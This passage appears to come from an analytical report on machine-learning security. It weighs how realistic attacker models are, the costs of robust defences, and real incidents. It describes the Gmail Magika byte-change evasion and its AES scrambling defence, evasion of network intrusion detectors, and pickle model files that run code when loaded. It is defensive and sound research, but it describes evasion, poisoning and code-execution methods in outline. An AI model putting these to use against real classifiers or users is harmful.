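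Language models could also weaken Facebook's activity layer, which relies on spammers having to post in bulk, by making ordinary users easier to imitate. If a model can run a thousand accounts that each post rarely and chat like ordinary people, patient spammers would no longer be rare. Facebook would then depend more on its content classifiers, and making them robust would matter more than it did in 2022. However, spammers would still need a copy of those classifiers, a good substitute or a great many queries to attack them with gradients.

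## How realistic are the attackers that research assumes?

Academic papers often assume an attacker who knows everything about the model or can query it many times, so that defences are tested hard. But an engineer deciding what to fix first needs to know how often deployed systems allow that much access, and whether anyone who had it would find the attack worth the effort.

### What researchers test

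Apruzzese and colleagues searched about 1,550 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defenses against them. Of these, 89 percent considered only deep learning. Sixty-three percent ran tests on images, while only 5 percent dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Just 20 percent included experiments on real machine learning systems, and 27 percent never mentioned economics.

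Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each paper is legitimate on its own, but the papers together leave gaps. A bank that keeps its transactions in tables may not use deep learning, so it would learn little about its own model from most of the 88 papers. In more than half of the papers, researchers tried to measure the cost of an attack or defence, but they often left out people's time and expertise. The review excluded machine learning conferences, where researchers published many of the defences for image classifiers, so its figures may not hold for the whole field.

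Papers define even basic terms differently. A white-box attacker knows the training data in one paper but not in another. A third paper uses "gray-box" for almost the same attacker that the second calls white-box. An engineer who compares the success rates of two "white-box" attacks may therefore be comparing attackers with different knowledge.

Some of the 88 papers considered more than the model itself. In one, the attackers exploited the step that shrinks a picture before it reaches the model. The shrunken picture showed something different from the original, and the model labelled the shrunken picture correctly. In another, researchers projected flat images of people in front of real self-driving cars. The cars stopped, as they were designed to do for a person. Adversarial training would not have helped in either case, because the model had not made a mistake.

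### What 271 practitioners report

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) checked the assumptions that earlier literature surveys gave for the six most studied attacks. Between April and July 2023, they asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access in one of their AI projects. One of the six attacks, property inference, uses a model's weights to work out characteristics of its training data.

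| Attack | Access that researchers assume | Access that practitioners report | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | The attacker alters 10 to 30% of the training data (13 of 16 papers) or more (3) | 6.6% let outsiders reach the training data; 30% use no public data | Researchers assume too much control |
| Backdoor | The attacker alters 10 to 30% of the data (20 of 32 papers) and can later submit an input with the hidden trigger | 4.7% let outsiders do both; 48% adapt a model made elsewhere | The direct route is rare, but a tampered outside model is a realistic one |
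| Evasion | White-box: the attacker has the model. Black-box: 100 to 1,000 queries (8 of 11 papers) | 4.1% allow the white-box attack; 34.6% allow attacks without access to the model | White-box access is rare, and few systems set a query limit in the range studied |
| Model stealing | 100 to 100,000 queries (25 of 40 papers) | 35.3% accept queries and show the outputs | Most systems that accept queries allow either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number |
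| Membership inference | The attacker submits records and sees the outputs | 37.3% allow this | Small, though some systems show outputs without accepting queries |
| Property inference | The attacker has the model's weights | 4.8% give outsiders the weights | The access is rare |

Research assumptions about attackers are most realistic for attacks that only need queries. About a third of the practitioners let outsiders submit inputs and see the results, which is all that black-box evasion, model stealing and membership inference require. A quarter gave outsiders no access to anything. Practitioners also commonly start from someone else's model, so a tampered model is a more plausible danger than an intruder rewriting a tenth of a company's data.

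Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker, but their figures on queries support a milder conclusion. Only 4.8 percent of respondents set a limit between 100 and 1,000 queries, the range used in most papers on black-box evasion. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million. About 24 percent of respondents allowed at least 1,000, which is more than half of those who allowed any. Existing attacks therefore already fit the query limits of many systems, though attacks that needed fewer than 100 queries would work on more.

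For poisoning, the mismatch is probably larger than the table suggests. Companies that keep outsiders away from their training data may still collect part of it from public sources, where anyone might tamper with it, but that doesn't give an attacker control of all the public data. If a company takes 40 percent of its training data from the web, an attacker would have to control a quarter of that web data to alter a tenth of the whole.

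The survey also groups clients with employees, so its figures for outsiders leave out customers with special access, such as a dishonest client who queries a bank's credit model. The answers are self-reported and come from volunteers, mostly in Europe and North America, who can describe only the access routes they know about. Access is only a precondition for an attack, so the 37.3 percent for membership inference is not the share of models that would leak anything.

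More than half of the respondents worked with inputs of fewer than 1,000 features, while even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The simplest explanation of adversarial examples depends on adding up thousands of tiny changes, so results on images may not carry over to these smaller inputs. More than a third of respondents needed answers in real time, which makes it hard to use defences such as randomised smoothing that run the model many times per input. Practitioners who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders less access. Access probably depends on the product, since a public translation service has to accept text from strangers however well its engineers understand the risk.

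### When an attack is worth the cost

Attackers who could compute an adversarial example may have an easier way to reach their goal. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give the example of someone who wants to change a patient's cancer diagnosis. Altering the scan so that a model misreads it takes much more work than altering the medical record. Similarly, malware authors can get past antivirus software with widely available "packing" tools, which disguise a program's contents.

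To be worthwhile, an attack has to earn more than the attacker's next best option, not just make a profit. Suppose a gang spends €20,000 on labour and stolen cards to build a substitute for a bank's fraud model, and each successful fraud designed with it earns €50 more than an ordinary one. The gang needs 400 successes for the extra earnings to cover the €20,000. If the bank retrains its model and the method stops working after 300, the gang would have done better with ordinary fraud.

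Raff and colleagues also calculate when a robust model is worth its cost to the defender. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that a robust version gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs c and a successful attack costs k. The calculation assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model misjudges attacks only as often as other inputs. The average cost per input is then:

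ordinary model: c(1 − p)(1 − A) + kp

robust model: c(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + kp(1 − A + z)

If mistakes on attacks and on ordinary inputs do equal harm, a robust model breaks even with a standard one at z = A × p, where z is the accuracy the robust model gives up, A is the standard model's accuracy, and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. With 95 percent accuracy and attacks making up 1 percent of inputs, the robust model can give up at most 0.95 percentage points. Bunzel measured an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, which would be worthwhile only if at least about 8 percent of inputs were attacks.

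The result changes if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary mistake. At 100 times the cost, with the other numbers unchanged, the robust model could give up almost 48 points and still break even. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudulent borrower moves the money to a country that won't return it. Their advice that most companies should put off robust models therefore depends on attacks being rare or causing fairly small losses.

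They also rate the likelihood of each attack, using their own judgement rather than measurements. They call white-box attacks "impractical", poisoning by anyone with less knowledge "unrealistic", and black-box and grey-box evasion "realistic". A few of the supporting claims are weak. They cite Mądry and colleagues for the claim that robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, but the seven-step method in that paper takes only about eight times as much. They also argue that a thief would find it easier to build a model than to steal one. That is unlikely if the original was expensive to train, and a gang that only wants to test its frauds can use an inferior copy.

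Raff, Benaroch and Farris presented a later version under the same title in 2025 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. The later version keeps the formulas and cases but adds that the ratings describe an average company, so an "impractical" attack may still be a concern for a particular company.

### Reducing the risk without a robust model

Most of the alternatives Raff and colleagues recommend are ordinary engineering. To guard against poisoning, a company can cryptographically sign each training example and its label, so that any later change is detectable. An attacker would then have to tamper with the data before it was labelled, or get a job as a labeller. Having several people label each example makes the latter harder. The company can also restore an earlier copy of the data if something goes wrong.

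To protect the people in the training data, they recommend differential privacy, which adds carefully chosen random noise so that no single record has much effect on the results. Merging rare categories into "other" makes this easier, because unusual records are the hardest to hide. Both measures reduce accuracy somewhat.

Evasion becomes harder if users must register with a credit card before querying the model, or if hand-written rules check its decisions. Regular retraining shortens the useful life of an attack, as it did for the gang above. Raff and colleagues also recommend that every company carefully check a random sample of predictions, because this puts a probable upper limit on p.

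An example with invented numbers shows how such a measure can compete with a robust model. Suppose the bank's model checks a million purchases a day and misjudges 1 percent of the ordinary ones. Each of these mistakes costs an average of €5 in phone calls, lost business and small frauds. Thieves also make 100 purchases a day designed to fool the model. Each success costs the bank €200, because the thief can keep using the card. A robust model would misjudge 1.5 percent of all purchases, including the attacks.

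The bank could instead add a rule that blocks a card's first purchase at an unfamiliar web shop until the customer confirms it in the bank's app. The rule stops 70 of the 100 attacks and costs €4,000 a day in messages and abandoned purchases.

| Choice | Ordinary mistakes | Successful attacks | Rule | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | €50,000 | €20,000 | – | €70,000 |
| Robust model | €75,000 | €300 | – | €75,300 |
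| Ordinary model with rule | €50,000 | €6,000 | €4,000 | €60,000 |
| Robust model with rule | €75,000 | €90 | €4,000 | €79,090 |

The robust model stops nearly every attack but still costs more than the ordinary one, because it makes 5,000 more mistakes a day. It would become cheaper at about 127 attacks a day, or if the average loss per attack rose to about €254. With the rule in place, adding the robust model would make sense only at about 423 attacks a day or more.

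The bank does not know how many attacks there are, and it would have to check many randomly chosen purchases to find out. If investigators checked 1,000 purchases and found no attack, the true share would probably be below 0.3 percent, but with a million purchases a day, that could still mean 3,000 daily attacks. To be fairly sure that there were fewer than 127 a day, they would have to check about 24,000 purchases without finding one. They would also have to distinguish purchases designed to fool the model from ordinary fraud.

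### Three well-known incidents

Raff and colleagues took most of their eight cases from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation. They excluded attacks that people carried out entirely by hand, which ruled out Microsoft's chatbot Tay, but they still use Tay as an example of a cheap remedy. Microsoft let the chatbot update itself from live Twitter data without human approval, and Raff and colleagues argue that reviewing the data and each new version would have greatly reduced the risk. That seems right, since a model that resists small changes to its inputs would still have learned from openly abusive messages.

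The second incident involved VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus products to scan. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, someone used a program called metame to turn one piece of ransomware into many variants. Some of these would not run, but products still classified them as the same ransomware. Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study* describes this as poisoning of the data that models use to recognise the ransomware.

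Raff and colleagues report finding no examples of poisoning by attackers with limited knowledge, but they do not discuss VirusTotal. The VirusTotal case looks like one, since the uploader only needed access to a public website. Signatures would not have helped, because the files were bad before anyone labelled them. The incident shows that outsiders can add bad data, but it is weaker evidence of harm, because wrong labels on files that do nothing are very different from a model that misses real ransomware.

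The third incident is the most expensive. According to a MITRE fact sheet (2023), "an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system" cost a foreign tax authority more than $77 million. AVID (2023) reports that, from 2018, two people in China got into a local government's tax system by hijacking the camera feed used for face recognition, then sent invoices from a fake company. AVID files the case under adversarial examples.

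Raff and colleagues interpret it differently. By their account, the fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes that responded like a live person. If so, the face in the video did look like the victim's, and a face recognition model could have identified it correctly. The failure was in trusting the camera's output. They suggest fingerprints or, better, a cryptographic key issued in person. The key is more convincing, because someone who can replace a camera's output might also be able to replace a fingerprint reader's.

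Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* describes a later attack of this kind, a test in which the identity verification company iProov replaced the live camera feed in software. Liaghati's talk *MITRE ATLAS* (2025) also included recent malicious attacks on the computers that host AI systems rather than on the models. The incidents mostly support Raff and colleagues' view that companies should protect the surrounding system first.

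### Why researchers still assume strong attackers

The survey is reassuring largely because companies keep their models private, but private models can leak. In one of Raff and colleagues' own cases, a face recognition company left its code and training data open to anyone through a badly configured web service. Grosse and colleagues also warn against basing a security assessment on settings that someone can change. A reviewer of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper pointed out that a defence can reasonably be designed for attackers who can only send queries, but shouldn't rely on them not knowing what the defence is.

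Some companies sell software that contains their model, so attackers can take it apart. Researchers did this with antivirus software from the security company Cylance. They found a list of trusted programs, copied text associated with that list into malicious files, and got the files classified as harmless. Raff and colleagues consider a robust model one of the few workable remedies in this case. They also make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. The bank in the invented comparison should therefore not treat its result as permanent, since one well-organised gang could push the number of attacks past 127 a day.

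Worst-case tests can also reveal weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Battista Biggio, a prominent researcher in the field, said in the 2022 Twitter discussion with Sophos that his group had never expected to get past a complete antivirus product, and had only wanted to show that some designs were much less secure than others. That is useful to know before a company builds a product around one of them. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest option for attackers if companies improve only their ordinary security.

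Falling costs could make that happen sooner. In early 2025, AI agents were already breaking some published defences for a few dollars each. If similar tools cut the gang's preparation costs from €20,000 to €2,000, it would need 40 successes instead of 400. Still, predictions of a sudden wave of attacks deserve caution. In 2020 the research company Gartner predicted that 30 percent of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022, but Apruzzese and colleagues found hardly any reported that year.

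Under-reporting might partly explain the small number of reported attacks, since a company has little reason to publicise a successful one. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how detectable attacks on their systems would be, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers spread so evenly around 50 that the researchers discarded the question as uninformative. This is another reason not to conclude much from the small number of reports.

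### Changing the threat models

In 2020, Evtimov and colleagues called for threat models that cover whole systems. The weaknesses they found in deployed products often came from the code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, if one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next would process it and behave unpredictably. Making either model more accurate would not have fixed this problem. They suggested judging a defence by how much work it adds for the attacker compared with the defender's effort.

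Apruzzese and colleagues turned this idea into specific requirements. They want researchers to state what the attacker knows and can change in every component, including the steps that prepare the input, and exactly what the attacker sees in return. Researchers should replace terms like "white-box" and "black-box" with perfect, limited or zero knowledge of a named component. They should then estimate the attacker's costs and gains to judge how likely the attack is, multiply that likelihood by the damage, and compare the result with the cost of a defence.

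A paper on card fraud written this way would say that the thief sees only whether a purchase goes through, risks losing a stolen card on each attempt, and could bribe an investigator instead. It would also report how many hours the attack took to build, which Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating from the code's dated change history.

Such estimates have to include everyone's losses. If ransomware gets past an antivirus product, the customer may have to pay the ransom while a contract protects the product's maker. A maker that counts only its own losses will spend too little on defence.

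Grosse and colleagues recommend more research on attacks that alter less than 10 percent of the training data, use fewer than 100 queries, or work without seeing the model's outputs. Apruzzese and colleagues caution that an attack that needs little access but a very sophisticated method is still unrealistic if a simple trick would achieve the same thing.

Researchers can't do all of this alone, because they rarely see inside a commercial system. Apruzzese and colleagues ask companies to publish outlines of their systems, as Facebook did for its spam filter, and to offer rewards and clear rules to outsiders who test them. They also want researchers to release their code without fear of blame for mistakes, since only 51 percent of the 88 papers came with public code. In the 2025 version of their paper, Raff and colleagues add that the field has no ready-made benchmark for a whole system, so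 researchers have no leaderboard on which to show that a blocking rule works better than a robust model.

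## Gmail's file classifier and network intrusion detectors

Outside researchers can rarely examine commercial security systems, but Google has published a study of one of its own. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing a few bytes of a malicious attachment could help it get through Gmail, and Google deployed the defence the researchers designed. By contrast, two specialists in network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in an organisation's traffic, argue that evading these detectors is mostly impractical and that costly defences may be unnecessary. Both conclusions can be right, because attackers have very different opportunities in the two settings.

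### How one mistake weakens Gmail's scanner

Gmail handles too many attachments to run its most advanced malware scanners on all of them. It first compares each file with the signatures of known malware. If nothing matches, other software identifies the file's type, such as a PDF or a Windows program, and sends it to a scanner for that type.

Magika, a small neural network, is one of the tools that identify a file's type. It reads only 1,536 bytes of each file (512 each from the beginning, middle and end) and chooses among 113 types (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024, *Magika*). It takes about 6 milliseconds per file when processing files in bulk. On a score that combines missed files and false matches, it reached 99 percent, while the best older tool reached 88. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that each day it sends the scanners for Microsoft Office documents several million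 files that would otherwise not have reached them.

Magika therefore makes Gmail safer against ordinary malware, but it also gives attackers a way to avoid the scanner meant to catch their files. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for a Windows program, the file goes to a scanner that is not built to recognise malicious PDFs. The attacker no longer has to fool the PDF scanner, which is much harder than fooling Magika. On Facebook, by contrast, a spammer who fools one layer still faces the others.

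Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that attackers could study Magika, which is public, and search for small changes to files that would mislead it. Gmail used Magika anyway, alongside older tools, because it was more accurate on many important file types.

### Thirteen bytes

Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had white-box access. This was realistic because anyone could download Magika and Gmail was running the same version, though few practitioners give outsiders that much access. The researchers checked that the versions matched by sending files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with the public model's.

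Their attack, adapted from one on language models, used gradients to find the bytes with the most influence on Magika's output, tried replacements, and kept the ones that helped most. In a first test on 1,130 files, changing five bytes made Magika misclassify files about 90 percent of the time. Because many of those files might no longer have opened, the researchers then changed only bytes that a program ignores when it opens the file. Across seven common formats, changing 13 bytes worked 90 percent of the time, and with more changes the attack always worked.

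These figures show how often Magika got the type wrong, not how often malware got through Gmail. With Gmail's permission, the researchers tested the whole system by sending an altered malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and it arrived. They had picked a PDF that popular antivirus products already missed, and had removed its file extension, which Gmail also uses to choose a scanner. A file without an extension may not open on the recipient's computer, although this one did on a recent version of Linux. The test shows that the weakness existed in a real product, but it doesn't show how much malware could have exploited it. The paper describes no case of criminals exploiting it.

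The number of bytes is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Nobody inspects an attachment byte by byte, and most common binary formats allow more than 1,000 harmless changes near the beginning, so an attacker has no reason to stop at 13 bytes. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and use the count mainly to compare defences.

### A defence that takes less than a microsecond

The researchers wanted Gmail to run a private model that attacks on the public one would not fool. Retraining Magika from a different random start reduced the success rate of attacks that changed ten bytes from 90 to 35 percent. But attackers who trained several models of their own and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once regained most of the lost success rate. Changing the network's design or which bytes it reads increased the computation the attack needed, but did not stop an attacker with enough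 computing power.

Adversarial training did worse. Preparing the model for changes of up to 10 bytes lowered its ordinary accuracy from 99 to 97 percent, and preparing it for 15 bytes lowered it to below 90. Attackers who changed more bytes than the model had trained on still succeeded almost every time. Gmail and Google Drive together check hundreds of billions of files a week, so losing two points could mean billions of extra mistakes. (The real number might be quite different, because the test set contained equal numbers of every file type and people's email does not.)

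The defence that worked uses part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes using a secret key and several rounds of mixing. Nasr and colleagues put each file's 1,536 bytes through a single round before passing them to the model, and trained the private model on bytes scrambled with the same key. One round leaves enough of a pattern for the model to learn from, but more rounds reduce its accuracy considerably. Attackers can train models with their own keys, but those models learn from differently scrambled data, so a change that fools them seldom fools Gmail's model.

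Even an attacker who trained 512 such models and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20 percent of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, thousands of times less than Magika needs. Google has deployed it in Gmail.

The defence does not depend on keeping the method secret, since the attackers in the tests knew everything except the key and the private model. Someone who obtained both could mount a white-box attack. An attacker could also learn from Gmail's responses, because anyone can open an account and see which attachments arrive. Nasr and colleagues report that attacking the private model directly works better than attacking substitutes, and that many random changes can also fool it.

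Gmail's secret key also does not protect other organisations that use the public model. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reported more than a million downloads a month. A company that uses the public version to route its own suspicious files may have the weakness Gmail had, unless it trains its own private version.

Several things made this research easy to use. The target was a live product, so a successful attack meant getting a malicious file into an inbox, not just lowering a benchmark score. Seven of the ten authors had also written the original Magika paper, and the defences were evaluated with help from Gmail's developers, who knew how much delay and lost accuracy the product could tolerate. The researchers aimed only to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the system, not to solve adversarial examples in general. Outsiders would have struggled to do the same because,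 although they could have attacked the public model, they had no way to install a defence in Gmail.

### Detectors that give no answer

A network intrusion detector watches traffic and alerts the organisation's staff when something looks like an attack. Machine learning detectors usually summarise each connection as a set of features, such as its duration and the size of its largest packet, and classify those. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026; first released in 2023) examines what an attacker would need to evade such a detector.

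An attacker would first need to know whether an attempt had worked. The detector sends its alerts to the security staff, so an outsider normally can't see them or use them to improve an attack or train a copy of the model. Some papers assume that the attacker has broken into the detector and can read its output. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that such an intruder could simply use trial and error, and that the organisation would by then have a security problem that is no longer about machine learning.

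Attackers also have much less freedom than research often assumes. Most studies let them edit the features directly, but real attackers can only send packets. They don't control the victim's replies, which determine some of the features. They can't lengthen a connection while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. A packet with a false length in its header never reaches its intended program, and changing a packet's contents may break the attack it carries. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on industrial networks, likewise explains that success rates measured on features systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve with real traffic.

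elShehaby and Matrawy found three published attacks that came close to being practical, and a catch in each. One adds random padding, which requires no knowledge of the model but can make the traffic easier to detect. Another infers the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times, which also vary with the load on the network. The third trains a substitute model, but assumes that the attacker has half of the target's training data.

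### A model that changes every day

Detectors also need regular retraining, because ordinary traffic and attacks change. To test how retraining affects evasion, elShehaby and Matrawy built three detectors, trained them on a public dataset from 2018, and retrained them daily. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the first day's model and the ability to change features directly. The table shows the results for PGD, the many-step attack from the research on image classifiers.

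| Detector | Measure | Before the attack | Same day | After one retraining | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | Accuracy | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| | Malicious traffic caught | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | Accuracy | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| | Malicious traffic caught | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | Accuracy | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
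| | Malicious traffic caught | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The paper emphasises that accuracy recovered to more than 90 percent after one day. But the researchers altered the harmless traffic as well as the malicious traffic, so false alarms, which an intruder would usually not want to cause, also lower the accuracy figure. The share of malicious traffic caught is more informative. The simple neural network missed almost no malicious traffic before the attack, but it still missed 10 to 14 percent after retraining. That could be enough to let in an intruder who can make several attempts.

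In the Gmail study, retraining Magika also weakened attacks aimed at a single earlier model, but attackers recovered by targeting many models at once. elShehaby and Matrawy did not test this kind of attack, which is another reason for caution.

### When the detector also blocks traffic

Some detectors sit in the path of network traffic and drop whatever they classify as malicious. The sender can then often tell whether something got through by whether a reply arrives. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, used only this feedback to train software that makes malicious traffic resemble ordinary traffic. The attacker knew nothing about the model, its features or its training data.

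The attack succeeded about 97 percent of the time on average against six detectors from the research literature. Against one of them, it reached 89 percent of its final success rate with 1,000 test probes. It also got past a defence with certified robustness, because the certificate covered only small changes to the features, and adding packets to a connection caused larger ones.

Learning to evade a particular detector typically took about an hour, after roughly 75 hours of general preparation that an attacker could do in advance. Retraining a detector once a day might therefore be too infrequent to prevent evasion, although elShehaby and Matrawy had assumed that an attacker would need at least a day or two. However, Liu and colleagues did not attack any deployed system. They also assumed that the detector would drop suspicious traffic without banning the sender, as many systems do to avoid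 cutting off innocent users who share an address. A system that banned senders would give attackers far fewer chances to learn.

The disagreement thus comes partly from discussing different products. The claim that outsiders cannot query a detector is convincing if the detector only sends alerts to staff, but much weaker if it blocks traffic, because outsiders can then see its decisions.

### Could a simpler model be enough?

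elShehaby and Matrawy argue that research on unrealistic attackers leads to "overly expensive defense mechanisms" that real intrusion detectors may not need. In May 2026 they followed this up with an experiment. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks to find out whether a sensible design could resist attacks without any special defence.

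Networks with fewer layers and fewer features generally resisted attacks better. The recommended design has one hidden layer, about 30 features, and ReLU, a common function that turns negative values into zero. In the hardest test, the attacker could shift each numerical feature by half its standard deviation. The attacks succeeded less than 30 percent of the time against this small network, but more than 50 and 60 percent of the time against two deeper networks that used all 123 features and had undergone adversarial training. The small network was almost as good at classifying ordinary traffic, and it trained in about 8 seconds.

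Using fewer features should make a network harder to fool, since each feature gives the attacker something else to change. But networks with only 12 features were sometimes easier to fool than those with 30, because each remaining feature had so much influence on the result.

The experiment's main comparison is between a small undefended network and large defended ones, so it leaves open whether adversarial training would have improved the small network further. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute much of ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, which had made many weak defences for image classifiers look strong. They used only three standard attacks, so a better attack might succeed more often.

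The extra computation is also a weak objection to adversarial training here. The largest network took 37 seconds to train normally. Adversarial training with seven attack steps takes roughly eight times as long, so it would finish in about five minutes. For a detector of this size, extra false alarms and the work of maintaining the defence are more likely to matter.

### When robustness work pays

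Four conditions explain most of the difference between Gmail and the intrusion detectors:

| Condition | Gmail before the defence | Detector that only alerts staff | Detector that blocks traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model or a copy | Anyone could download the same model | The model is private, and a good substitute needs similar traffic data | The same, but an attacker may not need a copy |
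| Feedback | Attackers can email themselves and see what arrives | Outsiders see almost nothing | A reply shows that the traffic got through |
| Freedom to alter the input | Most common binary formats have room for over 1,000 harmless changes | Traffic must stay valid, and attackers don't control the replies | The same, though adding packets can be enough |
| Harm of one success | A malicious file reaches someone who may open it | Staff may miss an intrusion | An attack reaches its target |

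Research on malware detectors shows how much an attacker's access to the model matters. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports tests on 1,000 malicious files that a neural network called MalConv could detect. Adding random bytes to the end of a file never fooled it, and adding bytes from harmless files worked at most 1 percent of the time. The only effective method tested used the model's gradients.

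Attackers who lack access to the real model can sometimes use a substitute. In *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022) altered a sample of the Petya ransomware until it fooled a model they could query freely on their own computer. When they uploaded it to VirusTotal, 40 antivirus products detected it, down from 59 for the original. This was only one sample, but it shows how useful a substitute can be when the attacker has a lot of freedom to alter a file. Most products still caught the altered sample, so a company using several would have had a good chance of stopping it.

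Even rare attacks can justify a defence if one success does enough harm. A single infected attachment, for example, can give an attacker a way into a company. Under Raff and colleagues' formula, a defence that reduced Magika's accuracy from 99 to 97 percent would be worthwhile only if about 2 percent of files were attacks, assuming that a successful attack did no more harm than an ordinary mistake. If a successful attack did 100 times as much harm, one attack in about 5,000 files would be enough. The formula also assumes that the defence works, but adversarial training failed when attackers changed more bytes. Scrambling the input has so few drawbacks that Google could justify it without knowing whether anyone had ever used the attack.

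Engineers control several of these conditions through decisions that may seem to have little to do with robustness. When Google published Gmail's classifier, it gave attackers a copy but also let researchers study the weakness. An organisation that switches its intrusion detector from sending alerts to blocking traffic may stop more attacks, but attackers can then see which of their attempts failed. A team that once had good reason to ignore evasion should therefore reconsider that choice whenever it publishes a model or changes what outsiders can see.

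## Model files that can run code

Google's researchers needed a private model and a secret key to protect Gmail's file classifier, but many weaknesses in machine learning systems have simpler fixes. For example, a model file from the internet can contain code that harms a computer as soon as someone loads the file. Security specialists have warned about this since at least 2011. A free file format that prevents it has been available since 2022, but developers were slow to switch.

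### How loading a model runs a program

A model in a computer's memory is a collection of Python objects, mostly large tables of numbers. To share it, a developer must turn these objects into a file, and Python's built-in tool for this is pickle. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and that Python carries them out when someone loads the file. Most of the instructions are harmless, such as those that create a number. But some can fetch almost any Python function by name, and others can call that function with arguments from the file.

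Ordinary models use these instructions, for instance, to call the function that turns stored weights back into a table. An attacker can use them to call a function that passes commands to the operating system. The commands run during loading, before the model receives any input, with the permissions of the person loading the file.

Suppose an analyst at the bank downloads a model to compare it with the fraud filter. A malicious file could copy the card transactions on the analyst's computer, or the passwords to other systems. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, researchers have found pickle files that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the bank's own model, and adversarial training wouldn't prevent the attack.

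Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many teams adapt models made elsewhere, which exposes them to this risk. Nearly half of the practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' 2023 survey had adapted such a model, yet no organisation in Microsoft's 2020 interviews named the supply chain as its top concern.

### Safer loading and scanning

Python's documentation has long warned against loading pickle files from untrusted sources. That advice is hard to follow on a site where anyone can upload a model, so developers added technical protection.

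PyTorch, the main library for building such models, introduced a restricted loader in 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. The loader accepts only a short list of functions that ordinary models need, so it rejects some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories (each holding a model's files and documentation) that offered only pickle files, and found that 15.4 percent contained a model the loader would reject. One was a language tool with more than a million downloads, built with the flair library. To keep such models working, flair's developers turned the restriction off in their own code, which removed the protection for its users.

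PickleBall, the researchers' own tool, analyses each library's code to produce a separate list for it. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8 percent of the 252 harmless ones. A team that needs one of the harmless models it didn't load must still either load that model without this protection or do without it.

A "safe" setting can also have flaws. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in mechanisms advertised as secure ways to load complete models, including the "safe mode" of the Keras library. Each vulnerability let a malicious file run code. Their survey of practitioners found that security-related names and claims in the documentation made people trust these settings.

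Scanners inspect a file before anyone loads it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) compared five model-sharing sites in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*. Only Hugging Face ran comprehensive automatic scans. At OpenMMLab, maintainers reviewed each contribution, and the other three sites documented no scanning of their own.

Scanners raise many false alarms because harmless and malicious models can call the same functions. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,859 recent pickle files with scan results on Hugging Face. The site had labeled 2,998 of them, about a third, "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues classed all 21 as harmless in their own tests. PickleScan, one of the site's scanners, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files. People who see a warning on a third of files and never find anything wrong will probably stop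 reading the warnings.

Scanners also miss attacks. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. Qin and colleagues tried three scanners on malicious files packaged in unusual ways that machine learning libraries can still open, and none could scan any of the files. Their scanner, DITTO, follows what a file would do with each function instead of relying on the function's name. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of 959 harmless ones. But they built the benchmark too, and DITTO may do worse when outsiders attack it, as many defences for image classifiers did.

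### A format that holds only numbers

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file contains a short description of the model's tables of numbers, followed by the numbers. It has no instructions for Python to carry out, so an attacker cannot use it to call a function of their choice when someone loads it. The numbers can still be harmful in other ways, for example if someone trained a backdoor into the model. Detecting a backdoor does require research on attacks against models.

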